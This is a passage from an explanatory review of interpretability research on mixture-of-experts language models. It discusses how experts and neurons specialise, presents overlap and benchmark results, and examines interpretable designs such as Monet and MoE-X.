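From the labels, they conclude that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering whole subjects. One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes closing brackets in LaTeX. Another, in an early layer, helps complete the names of chemicals after pieces such as "amine". A few are even narrower, such as an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

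To support this, they sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

However, finer clusters would give almost any expert a higher score. If we split a biology cluster into one for bees and one for bacteria, the measured difference may grow but can't shrink. The size of the increase carries some information, but we would need the same measurement on groups of dense neurons to know whether it is unusual.

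### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

If whole experts are the right unit, the neurons that matter for a subject should mostly sit together. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six MoE models. They scored each neuron by how much it adds to the residual stream:

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖

Here p is the expert's router weight for a token, a is the neuron's activation, w is the neuron's output vector, and the sum runs over the tokens in a set of texts. With a router weight of 0.2, an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 0.5, the neuron contributes 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.3 on that token.

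The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Most of these categories came in two formats, free text and multiple choice, which made nine groups of 128 documents each. The researchers split each group in half and, for each half, selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

| Sets of neurons compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same group | 58–74% |
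| Different groups | 15–24% |
| Random sets | about 6% |

The models use different neurons for different kinds of text, and some of this difference comes from format. For texts on the same subject but in different formats, the overlap in neurons averaged only 35% across the selection rates tested.

Expert boundaries explain part of which neurons are selected. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons for each group, a tenth of the experts held 53% to 84% of them. But the same neurons within an expert also tended to be selected for both halves of a group. When the top 6.25% were selected, the overlap between halves was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the neurons had been drawn at random within each expert, keeping the number from each expert unchanged.

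They then looked at the neurons they had selected for only one group. For each group, 13% to 23% of experts held significantly more than their share of these neurons, and together held 66% to 83% of them. Most of these experts also contain neurons that matter for other kinds of text. A label such as "code expert" could therefore correctly describe what the expert does most but leave out much of its computation.

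Experts with more of a group's neurons tended to receive more of that group's tokens. The median correlation was between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model (the paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71). Part of this correlation comes from how the importance score is calculated, since it includes the router weight and counts every token the expert receives. Correcting for the number of tokens reduced the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.38.

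The best evidence that these neurons matter comes from removing others. Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used texts from eleven domains to choose which neurons to keep, the model scored 0.6% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 63.4% when they used only the five domains that involve generating text. Both versions kept the same number of neurons, so the difference came from which ones were kept.

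All six models are MoE, so this study can't show whether routing produced the division. The importance score would work for a dense model if we set p to one. If a dense model showed the same overlaps, the domain structure would have little to do with routing.

### Specialisation without routers

Neurons can specialise even in networks that were not designed with experts. An early study of this, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), used an MoE structure to divide neurons into groups and found that neurons for the same function clustered together. Disturbing a group's activations significantly affected its function.

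Zhang and colleagues also found that the groups settled earlier in training than the individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in OLMoE. The ranking of experts by importance changed very little between successive saved versions of the model, while the ranking of neurons within experts kept changing. The neuron rankings in the first and last versions from pre-training had a correlation of only 0.34. So an expert can keep its apparent role while the neurons that carry it out change.

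The clearest evidence from dense models concerns rare tokens. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models by replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its average value and measuring how much the prediction loss changed. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had far more influence than the trend among the other neurons would predict. There was no such group for common tokens.

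The rare-token neurons tended to be active together. The number of independent patterns needed to describe their activity was 72% to 81% of the number of neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random groups.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, looked for signs that rare-token neurons form a module in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Based on the correlations between them, these neurons didn't form clearer clusters than random groups of neurons did. Particular attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) also didn't seem to direct rare tokens to them. Switching off the most influential head reduced the neurons' activity by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head and more than 40% for all the heads in a layer.

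Liu concludes that the specialists are spread through the layer instead of forming a module. The clustering test gives only limited support for this, because it looks for separate clusters among the rare-token neurons. It would also find no division if they all belonged to one module, which would fit the finding that they tend to be active together. One could check by adding the other neurons to the correlation network and testing whether the rare-token neurons form a separate cluster.

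A dense layer can contain specialised neurons without a router. An MoE model adds a ready-made division of its neurons and a record of when each part runs. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that this division only partly matches how the neurons specialise.

### Models designed to be interpretable

Some researchers have changed the architecture to make the division into experts more useful for interpretation. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) reasoned that experts in ordinary MoE models cover unrelated concepts because there are too few of them, so their model has 262,144 experts per layer.

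Storing every expert separately would take too much memory, so the model builds each one from a first layer and a second layer. One version stores 512 of each, and expert (i, j) combines first layer i with second layer j. This gives 512² = 262,144 experts from 1,024 stored layers. The training loss also favours confident routing, which should make the experts more distinct.

The experts aren't independent, though, since expert (3, 7) shares half its weights with expert (3, 8). A label can also miss the pattern an expert responds to. One expert labelled "chemical compounds" responds to the letters in "SO2" and "CCl4", but also to those in "Formula F1" and "R3", which don't look like compounds in context, so "letters in short codes with numbers" might be a better label.

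Monet slightly reduces performance. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt, for models trained on 100 billion tokens. Monet's better version splits each expert into left and right halves.

| Size of dense model / Monet | Dense | Monet, better version |
|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% |

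Park and colleagues compare this with the loss from inserting a sparse autoencoder into a finished model. Gemma 2 2B's score dropped from 57.1% to 47.3% when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the output of an MLP. That loss is much larger than Monet's, but Monet's is permanent, while a researcher can use an autoencoder for analysis and leave it out when the model is in use.

#### Sparse experts

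*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tries to make each expert's activity sparser. An MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which the neurons of unselected experts are all zero, but nearly every neuron in the selected experts is usually active. The paper's model, MoE-X, uses ReLU in the experts, which sets many neurons to exactly zero. In a chess model, this cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

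MoE-X also replaces the separate router with an estimate of which experts will have the fewest active neurons. It calculates the estimate from the averages and variances of each expert's weights, without running the experts first. Training can still change the routing because it changes those weights.

On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for the dense GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for a standard MoE model with Switch routing. The comparison with the standard MoE model is fairer, because MoE-X used about 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 Small uses 124 million. In that comparison, making the small version more interpretable reduced its performance somewhat, but the medium version did slightly better than its standard counterpart (14.8 against 15.4).

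To measure interpretability, Yang and colleagues trained models to predict chess games written in standard notation. The position on the board gives a known set of concepts, such as which piece stands on a given square. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the neuron that best identifies each concept, averaged over all concepts. "Reconstruction" measures how well the board can be recovered from all the neurons together. All models had the same number of active parameters.

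| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210–0.212 | 0.283–0.312 | 0.482–0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard MoE model did clearly better than the dense one. This time the measurements covered all tokens, not just those routed to each expert, because neurons in unselected experts counted as zero. MoE-X barely improved coverage further. Its better reconstruction came almost entirely from ReLU, since ReLU with an ordinary router already gave 0.829. Monet did worse than the dense model on both measures, even though its designers had built it to have monosemantic experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because Monet's routing method links their scores.

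Coverage picks the best neuron for each concept, but the models still differ in how many neurons it can pick from. The standard MoE model and MoE-X have 16,384 per layer, while the dense model has 4,096. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. If the two experiments are comparable, widening a dense model improved coverage more than adding experts did. A dense model with 16,384 neurons per layer would be the most useful addition to the table. It would need far more computation per token, so if it matched the MoE models, their advantage would be providing the extra width with less computation.
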